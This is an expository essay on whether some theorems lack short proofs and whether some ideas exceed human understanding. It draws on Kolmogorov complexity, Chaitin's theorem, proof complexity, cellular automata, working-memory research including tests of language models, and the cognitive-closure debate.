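The cycle double cover conjecture has a short proof that people missed for about fifty years. The conjecture concerns networks, such as a town's roads, in which closing any one road still leaves a way round. According to the conjecture, the town can always plan circular bus routes so that every road lies on exactly two of them. An OpenAI system proved this in July 2026 in under an hour. Spencer notes in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!* that the proof fills two pages and uses only knowledge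 available since the 1980s.

It is harder to find a clear example of a proof that is difficult because its concepts are new. One candidate is OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Her first reaction was that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She found the new code at the centre of the proof alien, but thought a more natural proof might exist. If so, the strangeness would come from the machine's route to the theorem, not the theorem itself.

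Some theorems provably have no short proof. Suppose a formula could give an upper limit on the length of any theorem's shortest proof, based on the length of the theorem. A computer could then find out whether any given statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that limit. But Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for the statements of arithmetic. So for any such formula, some theorems need proofs longer than the limit it gives.

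Showing that one particular theorem has no short proof is much harder. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings of 1,000 symbols has 1,699 digits, so nobody can try them all, and nobody knows whether there is a much faster way to search. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Formal proofs are quick to check, so if the answer is yes, a computer could find a proof in a reasonable time whenever a reasonably short one exists. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's October results brought an answer any closer. The company's AI had solved under 10 per cent of the problems it attempted, he added, and nobody can say how many of the others have short proofs.

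### Most strings have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov first published on the idea in 1963. A string of a million 0s has a very low complexity, because the program needs only the instruction "print 0 a million times". The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two.

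Simple counting shows that few strings are like the million 0s. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. The number of programs that are at least ten bits shorter is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + ⋯ + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits can be printed by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. That is fewer than one in 512. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 2,047 possible programs of ten bits or fewer. A record of a long series of coin tosses therefore almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

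### Chaitin's theorem and truths "for no reason"

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin used Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof. For any formal system that can handle basic arithmetic and proves only true statements, there is a number *c* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than *c*.

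To see why, imagine a program that goes through all the proofs in the system in order of length. It stops when it finds a proof that some string has a complexity greater than a million, and prints that string. Suppose the program, including its proof checker, is 100,000 bits long. If it ever printed a string, that string's complexity would be at most 100,000, because this program prints it. But the system would have proved that the complexity is greater than a million. The system proves only true statements, so the program must search for ever, and no such proof exists.

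Statements of this kind are nevertheless easy to produce. If someone tosses a coin two million times, the chance that the record of the tosses has a complexity of a million or less is under one in 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. So the claim that its complexity is greater than a million is almost certainly true, but the system cannot prove it.

Chaitin thought the limit reflects how much information the axioms contain, and he compared going beyond it to getting a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) shows that this is wrong. The limit depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and one admittedly odd numbering makes it zero both for a very weak arithmetic and for the whole of set theory. With any numbering, the lowest possible limit comes from the first program on the list that runs forever without the system being able to prove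 that it does, because the system cannot rule out that this program will one day print the string in question. Adding a few facts about such programs to a weak system's axioms can even give it a higher limit than a strong system has, though it will still prove hardly any mathematics.

Long axioms aren't necessarily powerful, either. Raatikainen imagines a huge, complicated list of equations such as 5 = 5 that all follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. Van Lambalgen's *Algorithmic information theory* (1989) had already criticised Chaitin's claims. These objections don't refute the theorem, since every system still has some limit, but the limit doesn't measure how much a system can explain.

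Chaitin's most striking claim is about a number he called Ω. Ω is the probability that a computer eventually stops when it reads its program bit by bit from coin tosses, in a language where no complete program is the beginning of another. Each program of *k* bits that stops adds 1/2ᵏ to Ω, so a three-bit program that stops adds an eighth.

Someone who knew the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω could find out whether any program of up to 1,000 bits ever stops. They would run all programs side by side and add up the contributions of those that stopped, until the total reached the value given by the known digits. If another program of up to 1,000 bits stopped after that, it would add at least 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ and push the total above Ω, which is impossible, so any program of that length still running will never stop. This would settle many famous conjectures, because a program that looks for a counterexample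 stops only if the conjecture is false. A formal system that proves only truths can establish only finitely many of Ω's digits.

In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin concluded that these digits are "true for no reason". He wrote in *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega* that they cannot be understood without compression. In *The Halting Probability Omega*, he made the weaker claim that they are true for "no reason simpler than they are". This claim is much easier to defend. It depends on his view, in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, that the reason for a mathematical truth is its proof and that an explanation has to be simpler than what it explains.

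On a broader view of what counts as a reason, each digit of Ω does have one, because it depends on which programs stop. People know, for example, that if a certain 50-bit program ran for ever instead of stopping, Ω would be smaller by exactly 1/2⁵⁰. Mathematicians have also proved that half the digits are 1 in the long run. So they understand a good deal about Ω, but they can't work out from this whether its ten-thousandth digit is 0 or 1.

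Unprovability is also relative to a formal system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that when one system cannot prove a statement, mathematicians might still establish it by some other conclusive argument. Such an argument is unlikely for a digit of Ω, because adding the digit as a new axiom makes it provable without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

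### How a stronger system shortens proofs

The length of the shortest proof depends on the system too, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 with his speed-up theorem. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a statement in its language that amounts to this:

*This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols.*

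One candidate for a true result with no short proof is the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So the statement is true as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths. Peano arithmetic can also prove it, by checking each of the finitely many strings of fewer than a googolplex symbols and showing that none is a proof of the statement. But even the shortest proof has at least a googolplex symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

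The previous paragraph proved the same statement in a few lines by assuming that Peano arithmetic can be trusted, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. A stronger system that includes this assumption therefore has a short proof of the statement. Gödel's general theorem concerns a series of systems, each of which can reason about more complicated sets than the one before. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorems have a proof of length *L* in one system but no proof shorter than *f*(*L*) in the system before it.

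Whether a theorem's proof is irreducibly long therefore depends on the system used to prove it. A theorem with an impossibly long proof from Lean's usual axioms might have a one-page proof from a new axiom, but mathematicians would need some reason to believe that axiom.

### Pigeons, holes and new definitions

New definitions can also shorten proofs, without requiring new assumptions. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit into *n* holes with at most one pigeon in each. A child can see why, because one pigeon is left over once every hole has a pigeon.

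A solver receives the pigeonhole principle as a list of simple statements. For three pigeons, A, B and C, and two holes, there are nine. Three have the form "A is in hole 1 or hole 2", one for each pigeon. Six have the form "A and B are not both in hole 1", one for each pair of pigeons and each hole. The solver has to show that the nine cannot all be true. Resolution does this with a single rule. It combines "X or P" with "Y or not P" to get "X or Y", because P cannot be both true and false.

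| Statement used | Result |
|---|---|
| A is in hole 1 or hole 2 | (starting point) |
| A and B are not both in hole 1 | A is in hole 2, or B is not in hole 1 |
| A and C are not both in hole 2 | B is not in hole 1, or C is not in hole 2 |
| C is in hole 1 or hole 2 | B is not in hole 1, or C is in hole 1 |
| B and C are not both in hole 1 | B is not in hole 1 |

Four more steps, with the holes swapped, show that B is not in hole 2. The last two steps contradict the statement that B is in one of the holes, which makes ten steps in all.

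Ten steps are easy to follow, but the number grows quickly. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of holes. For n holes, the obvious proofs are roughly 2ⁿ steps long, because they treat each set of holes that some of the pigeons might occupy separately. With 100 holes, that is more than 10³⁰ steps. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* notes that, by Haken's result, these proofs are almost the shortest possible. Adding pigeons makes the impossibility even more obvious to a person, but mathematicians later proved that resolution still needs exponentially long proofs.

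Stephen Cook avoided this by allowing the proof to define new terms. Suppose four pigeons did fit into three holes without sharing. We can remove the fourth pigeon and the third hole. If another pigeon was in the third hole, we move it into the hole the fourth pigeon left. Now three pigeons fit into two holes without sharing. Doing the same again fits two pigeons into one hole without sharing, which is impossible.

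In Cook's proof, a new variable means "pigeon *p* is in hole *h* after the move". It is true exactly when *p* was already in *h*, or when *p* was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in *h*. The solver can then derive the usual list of statements for the smaller problem. *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) puts the proof's length at about *n*³ statements for each removal and *n*⁴ altogether, up to a constant factor. For 100 holes, *n*⁴ is 100 million. The paper also presents a proof that needs only about *n*³ statements in total.

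The definitions save the solver from repeating itself, but they don't let it prove anything new, because anybody could replace each new variable with its definition. Samuel Buss later found short proofs in another standard system by formalising counting, as *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) recounts. His method is closer to what the child does, and the running count of colours that shortened the domino proofs works similarly. In each case a long proof became manageable when somebody introduced the right concept.

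A more powerful proof system may not help if it has the wrong concepts. In October 2026, with substantial help from Claude and GPT models, Braun studied a version of the pigeonhole principle in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*. The proofs he considered can use equations about whether a sum is odd or even, which ordinary resolution handles badly. He showed that they still need exponentially many lines, so being able to tell odd from even evidently doesn't make up for being unable to count. With 2³² holes, or about four billion, his formula gives a minimum of more than 10⁵⁵ lines.

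These proofs can also be shortened without new definitions. According to *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007), every short proof then known used new definitions, intermediate lemmas or a rule for substituting one formula for another, and the paper added a proof that uses none of them. Still, Haken's theorem shows that a gigantic machine proof doesn't always mean the result is complicated. The solver's proof for 100 pigeonholes would be gigantic, even though children know the fact it proves.

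### Wolfram's computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created the software Mathematica, has argued that some processes have no shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict what it will do without going through almost as many steps as the process itself.

His examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one above. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern spreads by one cell on each side per row. Every second cell in a row is always white, so we can number only the others 0, 1, 2 and so on from the left edge.

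Rule 90 has a shortcut. Cell *k* of row *t* is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of *k* lines up with a 1 in the binary form of *t*. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so the black cells in row 5 are 0 (000), 1 (001), 4 (100) and 5 (101). The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, so anyone can work out a cell in the millionth row by comparing 20 pairs of digits. Wolfram gives similar examples that take 20 steps instead of a million.

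Nobody has found such a shortcut for Rule 30. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if the cell to its upper left is black and the other two above it are both white, or if the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black. These are the first five rows:

```
. . . . # . . . .
. . . # # # . . .
. . # # . . # . .
. # # . # # # # .
# # . . # . . . #
```

The centre column begins black, black, white, black, black and continues like a series of coin tosses. Its Kolmogorov complexity is still very low, because a program needs only the rule and the number of rows to generate it. Wolfram points out that such a short description does not provide a quick way to work out the colour of a particular cell.

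In 2019 Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* offered prizes for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. The column does not start repeating in the first billion rows, but that does not rule out repetition later. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an independent project. The project describes a proof that every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats, with a period that is a power of 2. But the periods grow quickly, reaching 4,194,304 rows by the 54th diagonal, and the centre column moves further from the edge with every row.

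More is known about Rule 110, a similar automaton that can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row. Neary and Woods (2011) explain in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that predicting it is "P-complete". This means that if a huge number of processors working in parallel could predict it very quickly, they could do the same for every problem that one ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most experts doubt that they could, but nobody has proved that they can't. The result also doesn't rule out a smaller shortcut, such as one that halves the work.

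Wolfram goes much further and claims that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple will tend to be irreducible. But he writes only that he "strongly suspects" this. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) defined irreducibility exactly in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They proved that if a process meets their definition, no method can find its *n*th state faster than simulating it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) acknowledges that nobody had yet shown that Rule 110 meets the definition.

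Wolfram has since proved some restricted cases by brute force. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), he ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. The machines that always stop together compute 189 different functions. For eight of these functions, even the fastest machine takes about 2*n*² steps on an input of *n* binary digits. This proves that no machine of this size computes them faster, but a larger machine might.

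Even an irreducible process may be easy to understand on a larger scale. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks and found simpler rules for how the blocks behave. This worked for some automata that can carry out any computation. People who want to know about the weather don't need to predict every molecule of air, so they may still be able to explain it even if the motion of the molecules is irreducible.

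### Limits that machines share

These theorems apply to machines as well as people. The counting argument covers every program, and Chaitin's theorem covers every formal system. Faster hardware also helps little against exponential growth. If a pigeonhole proof takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer that is a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more holes in the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will be no better at dealing with proofs a googol symbols long, and will have to look for mathematics that they can compress.

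People are at a disadvantage to machines only if every proof of a result is too long for a person and at least one is short enough for a machine. The colour of the billionth cell in Rule 30's centre column may be such a result. Wolfram's team has computed it, but no person could do so by hand, and nobody knows a shorter way. The result about Pythagorean triples with a 200-terabyte proof may be another, though nobody has ruled out a short proof. The general theorems cannot confirm either example.

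We also can't infer much from the theorems about which questions people will ask. A string chosen at random is almost certainly incompressible, but mathematicians don't choose their problems at random. Chaitin remarked that he didn't know why anyone would want to prove what the digits of Ω are. Still, a natural question can have an answer with no pattern behind it. Anyone who has seen the first few rows of Rule 30 might wonder what the billionth row looks like.

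Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that human mathematics is a vanishingly small part of all valid mathematics, and that it differs from the rest in how well it compresses. They tested this on Lean's library Mathlib, where definitions build on earlier definitions in many layers. They compared each entry's length as written with its length after repeatedly replacing every term with its definition until only the most basic symbols remained. Entries in the deepest layers were about as long as those in the shallowest layers, but their expanded lengths grew exponentially with depth.

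This is good evidence that layers of definitions make advanced mathematics short enough to read, but weaker evidence that the problems people care about will always have short solutions. Mathlib consists mostly of results that people managed to prove and thought worth writing down, so it would look compressible even if many of the problems they gave up on had no short solution.

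## How much can a human mind hold at once?

Layers of definitions keep advanced mathematics short on the page, but a reader still has to hold several ideas in mind at once to see how they fit together. Psychologists call this ability working memory. It keeps information ready for use, such as the digit to carry in a sum, and the usual estimates of its capacity range from three to seven items. People can still understand things with thousands of parts because one item can stand for many others.

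### From seven items to four

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, compared two limits that psychologists had measured separately. People asked to identify a single tone they hear start making mistakes once there are more than about six possible tones. Most people can repeat about seven digits or words after hearing a list once. Miller suspected that the similarity was only a coincidence.

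Miller's more lasting idea was that people remember chunks, groups they have learned to treat as single items. The string 110010111001101100 has 18 digits, too many for most people to repeat after one hearing. Someone who knows binary numbers can read it in threes as 6, 2, 7, 1, 5, 4 and remember only six digits. Miller described how his colleague Sidney Smith drilled himself in codes like this until he could repeat about 40 binary digits.

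Chunks also make the limit hard to measure, because a person who repeats seven digits may have grouped them into three or four chunks without mentioning it. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) called Miller's seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. He collected experiments in which people had little chance to group or rehearse the items, for instance because there were too many at once, and found a limit of three to five chunks. His later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, describes a central store that holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

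Psychologists still disagree about the nature of this limit. On the slots theory, memory has about four places, each holding one item precisely, and people guess about anything left over. On the resource theory, memory has no maximum number of items. They all share a fixed supply of some resource, so each extra item makes the memory of the others less precise, until recall is no better than chance.

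Schneegans and Bays (2016), in *No fixed item limit in visuospatial working memory*, tested this by asking people to point to where an object had been. As the number of objects rose from one to eight, people's pointing became steadily less consistent. It also became steadily slower, even when they had the right object in mind. If people had only two or three slots, their performance on the objects they remembered should have stopped getting worse once the slots were full. But if memory is a flexible resource, people should also be able to hold more items by remembering each less precisely, and *Visual Working Memory Cannot Trade Quantity for Quality* concludes that they can't. Some theories now combine the two ideas, with a maximum number of items and a loss of precision as items are added up to that maximum.

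The dispute makes little practical difference to someone reading a proof. A fifth idea may push out one of the other four or blur all of them, and either way the reader loses track of how the ideas fit together.

### How many variables can people relate?

Recalling a list of digits tests how much people can store, but understanding depends on how things are related. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, therefore proposed measuring capacity by the number of things a person can relate in a single step. Seeing that 2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9 means relating four numbers, because you can't tell whether the proportion holds from only three of them.

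Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, looked for the limit with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Their participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. Each problem had a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic, and an unfinished description that the participant had to complete correctly. One topic was people's taste in cakes. Suppose eight kinds of cake received these ratings out of ten:

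| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate, iced | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Carrot, iced | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Chocolate, plain | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Carrot, plain | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Among iced cakes, the preference for fresh is 3 points stronger for chocolate than for carrot. This is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. Among plain cakes the gap is only 1 point, so icing widens it by 2, which is a three-way interaction. In a four-way interaction, that 2-point difference depends on another variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low-fat. The graph then has 16 bars, and a five-way interaction needs 32.

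Harder problems also contain more to read, so the researchers compared each one with two easier problems that together had the same number of bars and about as many words. They compared a three-way problem with two two-way problems, and a four-way problem with two three-way problems. Accuracy and speed both dropped significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, these experienced readers of graphs did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying, "I kept losing information." The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

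In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) later gave 86 students a version of the task without the five-way problems. Each student answered two questions of each kind.

| Problem | Correct answers | Students with both right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 75 | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 65 | 36 seconds |
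| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 63 | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 50 | 65 seconds |

The graphs and sentences stayed on the screen until the students answered, so the students didn't have to remember them. They still did worse when they had to relate more variables at once. But after an example and some practice, most could manage a four-way interaction, even though they had known little about interactions beforehand. Their scores declined gradually, and the evidence for a sharp limit at five comes from the 30 people in the earlier experiment.

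Graeme Halford drew a much bigger conclusion in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), saying that we would be unable to understand a five-dimensional world. This doesn't follow from his experiment. Anyone with a pencil can work out a five-way interaction from 32 bars with 31 subtractions, each involving two numbers, and can explain what the answer means. Mathematicians also understand a good deal about spaces that nobody can picture. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing of equal balls is densest in eight dimensions. Thomas Hales had solved the three-dimensional version, the problem about stacked oranges.

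### What chess masters remember

The strongest evidence that training changes what counts as one item comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but can rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four.

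Chase and Simon then placed the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising familiar groups, such as pieces that defend one another, and remembering each group as a chunk, rather than from a better memory in general. A player who recalls 20 pieces but has room for only five chunks must be fitting about four pieces into each.

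The players' timing gave some evidence of these groups. They tended to put pieces down in quick bursts, and Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks. Chase and Simon suggested that short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. Recognising a whole game made little difference to recall. In a further test, the master knew four of the nine positions and recalled 83 per cent of the pieces in those, compared with 79 per cent in the others.

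This was a very small study with a single master, and later work changed one of its findings. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments with random boards. In all but Chase and Simon's, the strongest players recalled more than the weakest. The advantage is small, about one piece for every 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. On real positions, it is about five pieces for the same difference in rating.

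The small advantage fits the theory of chunks rather well, because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and somebody who knows more patterns will spot more of them. A computer program that learned patterns from real games also recalled more pieces from random boards as it learned more patterns. Still, a scrambled board is a little like a record of coin tosses, with hardly any structure that even an expert could use to shorten its description.

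### How a definition makes room

Definitions do for physics and mathematics what familiar patterns do for chess. Suppose a car with a mass of 1,000 kilograms travels at a steady speed, covering 20 metres in 2 seconds. The driver accelerates for 5 seconds and then holds a new steady speed, covering 60 metres in 3 seconds. What was the average force on the car while it accelerated? Using only distances, times and mass, the answer is

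force = mass × (*d*₂/*t*₂ − *d*₁/*t*₁) / *t*

The formula relates seven quantities, more than anyone in Halford's experiment could handle. The definitions of speed and acceleration split it into smaller steps, most of which relate three quantities and none more than four. Speed is distance divided by time, so the car went from 10 metres per second to 20. Acceleration is the change in speed divided by the time it took, which is (20 − 10)/5, or 2 metres per second squared. Force is mass times acceleration, or 2,000 newtons.

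An engineer can then use force as a single item when defining the work done on the car as force times distance. If every new concept combines three earlier ones, a concept ten layers up can stand for 3¹⁰, or 59,049, basic items. Someone who defines it still has to think about only those three concepts and the new one. In this way, mathematics can keep growing without readers needing larger memories, which fits the pattern that Aksenov and colleagues found in Lean's library.

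Chunking hides how the parts of a concept are related, which *Planning Following Stroke* illustrates with speed. A driver who reads the speedometer has one number to think about instead of three, but that number doesn't show how speed depends on distance and time. To work out what would happen if the same trip took twice as long, the driver has to go back to the definition. Understanding a concept therefore requires people to unpack it as well as use it. A student who has learned the word "force" but can't say what force depends on doesn't understand the concept.

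### Writing, training and sharing the work

All these experiments measure what people can do in seconds or minutes, mostly with unfamiliar material and without writing anything down. With more time and some paper, people can get around much of this limit. Checking Cole's factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is a long calculation, but on paper each step needs only a few digits at a time. Working on paper lets a person follow an argument of almost any length.

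Training takes longer but changes how much people can take in at once. By the usual estimate, a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. Gobet and Simon cite an earlier proposal that reaching a high level takes about 10,000 hours of practice, or ten years. A specialist may take in the theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as one item, where everyone else sees a page of symbols, so a proof that overwhelms one mathematician can be manageable for another.

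Dividing the work among many people also helps, as it did with the classification of finite simple groups, but only if someone has an idea of how the parts fit together. If a million people each followed one piece of the proof about Pythagorean triples, together they could be sure that the result holds, but none of them could explain why. By contrast, anyone can hold the whole colour argument about the dominoes in mind.

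An unfinished forum post, *Draft/WIP*, argues that working memory still limits what people can invent. The first person to form a concept has to hold all its parts in mind at once, while later students can learn it ready-made. Whiteboards help only somewhat, so some concepts may be too complex for even the best people in a field to create.

The argument has some force, because few people invent a concept by following instructions. But it works only if some concepts have parts that can't first be grouped into smaller concepts. Even a five-way interaction can be grouped, by giving one name to "preference for fresh" and another to the way that preference changes with flavour. Experiments that prevent grouping can't show whether any important idea has parts that can't be grouped.

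### Do language models have similar limits?

A language model can look back at any earlier word in its input, so unlike a person, it doesn't have to keep a list in a small working memory. Yet some models make mistakes much like people's on the N-back task, a standard test of working memory. The task is to say whether each letter in a stream matches the one *N* places earlier. In the 2-back version, the second K in F, K, R, K is a match. The second R in R, F, K, R is a lure, because it repeats a letter from three places back.

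Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models on this task. The score measures how well a model separates matches from other letters, where 0 is chance. The median score fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, the models wrongly accepted a median of 79 per cent of letters that matched one place away from the right position, but only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

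The models could have failed by attending to the wrong letter or by misreading the right one. Gong examined the parts of each model that contribute most to performance on this task. When the models missed a real match, those parts had attended to the wrong place in only 16 per cent of cases at 2-back, and in 7 or 8 per cent at 3-back and 4-back. Gong then partly erased the identity of the competing letters inside the models. Scores rose in 42 of 43 combinations of model and task, and the largest model scored higher at 3-back with the erasure (3.38) than at 2-back without it (2.42). The experimenter must already know which letter matters, so the method can help diagnose the problem but is not a practical way to fix it.

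The models' difficulty is thus more like that of Du and Sun's students, who had the whole graph in front of them, than that of someone who has forgotten a phone number. Gong notes that the result is consistent with theories in which interference between items causes human errors. But the models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how many letters a leading model could handle.

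Larger tasks are difficult too. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test in which 20 models had to follow up to 500 instructions at once, and the best model followed 68 per cent. No person could keep 500 instructions in mind either, though a patient one could tick them off a list. AI developers use similar methods for long proofs. Axiom's agents wrote down their work on the classification as Lean code, so the finished proof isn't evidence that any one model held the whole argument at once.

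## Are some ideas beyond any human mind?

Paper, training and colleagues can help a person whose memory is too small for a long argument, but they would not help someone whose mind could not form one of its concepts. Philosophers call this inability cognitive closure. If people are closed to some truths, a machine might find one that no explanation could ever make them understand. The debate about closure has mostly concerned human consciousness, and it began long before AI systems proved famous conjectures, so its arguments may not apply to mathematics and physics.

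### Problems, mysteries and bounded minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky divided unanswered questions into problems, which people could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they never will. How living things pass on their traits was a problem until biologists worked out the structure of DNA. In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) compares this division with Chomsky's view of language. Chomsky thinks children learn a language so easily because they have an inborn sense of how grammar works, and that they could not learn one with a radically different grammar in the same way. He supposes scientists likewise rely on an inborn "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories accessible to them but not others. Chomsky offers no complete list of mysteries because he doesn't think anyone can draw a sharp line between them and problems that are still unsolved.

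The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for a similar limit, which he called epistemic boundedness, without relying on evolution. A brick learns nothing because it has no structure to learn with. Anything that learns must have some structure, and Fodor could not see how that structure could fail to restrict the beliefs the learner can hold. He concluded that there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". His argument covers machines too, although a machine with a different structure would presumably have different limits.

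Vlerick accepts that every mind has such restrictions but argues that they need not put any part of the world out of reach, because there is usually more than one way to represent the same thing. Suppose one creature locates a point in a square by its coordinates, 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way up. Another cannot think in coordinates but can divide the square into quarters, choose one, and divide that one again. It would describe the same point as upper left, then lower right, then lower left, and could go on until it was as precise as the first.

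This is a good objection to Fodor, since a mind that can't represent something in one way may still be able to represent it in another. But it doesn't show that every truth has a version that suits human minds, or that such a version would be short enough to use. The pigeonhole principle, for example, is obvious to a child, but resolution proofs of it soon become too long to write out.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

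The philosopher Colin McGinn named cognitive closure and gave it its usual definition. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, he says a type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot be extended to grasp it. Closure is usually relative to a kind of mind, so armadillos are closed to arithmetic but people are not. Things can exist even if some minds are closed to them, as electrons do although monkeys cannot conceive of them.

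McGinn argued in 1989 that people cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experiences. People could look for this property by examining their own experience or by examining the brain. Someone who examines a pain learns what it feels like but not how it depends on nerve cells. Examining a brain reveals objects and processes arranged in space, and McGinn challenges his readers to imagine one that would make clear why the brain's owner feels anything.

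Scientists can also infer the existence of things they cannot see, as they did with molecules. But McGinn thinks they introduce such things only to explain what they have observed. What they observe in a brain is physical, and he holds that everything physical has a purely physical explanation, so he thinks they will never need P to explain it. He concludes that nobody will ever find P. He adds that a much more intelligent descendant of ours would fail too if it formed its concepts in the same way.

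McGinn meant this to be reassuring. If he is right, consciousness depends on the brain as naturally as bile depends on the liver, and it seems miraculous only because people can't form the concept that would explain it.

The main weakness of McGinn's argument is that it considers the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers who study consciousness use both together, comparing what people report about their experiences with what instruments record in their brains. Their evidence therefore includes experiences, and explaining it might require a new concept. McGinn could reply that such comparisons produce only a list of correlations, but he would have to show that no theory could be developed from them.

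Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument gives no reason to expect closure in mathematics. It concerns concepts that people get from perception or introspection, and McGinn remarks that mathematical concepts don't seem tied to either. His later essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized* lists ten kinds of closure, including a mathematical kind that covers unsolved conjectures and endless decimals. This stretches the term a long way. The Riemann hypothesis was an unsolved conjecture until November 2026, and people can't take in an endless decimal because of its length, not because they lack a concept.

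### The argument from other animals

Most defenders of closure also rely on a comparison with other animals. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), who reject the conclusion, describe the comparison in *The end of science?* It has four steps:

1. Dogs cannot grasp prime numbers.
2. The reason is the way their brains work, so no amount of teaching would help.
3. Humans are animals too, and their brains also evolved to deal with practical problems.
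4. There may therefore be truths that humans cannot grasp because of the way their brains work.

Chomsky calls the existence of limits on human understanding a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. The psychologist Steven Pinker and McGinn both argue that evolution is economical, so it would not have produced a brain able to understand the whole universe if our ancestors could manage without one.

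But our ancestors had no more use for prime numbers than dogs do, and people understand them anyway. McGinn explains such knowledge as a by-product of faculties that were useful for other reasons, and says that we have to consider each area of knowledge separately. That seems right, but it means we can't infer the limits of human understanding from what our ancestors needed to know, because the ability to understand any particular truth might be another by-product.

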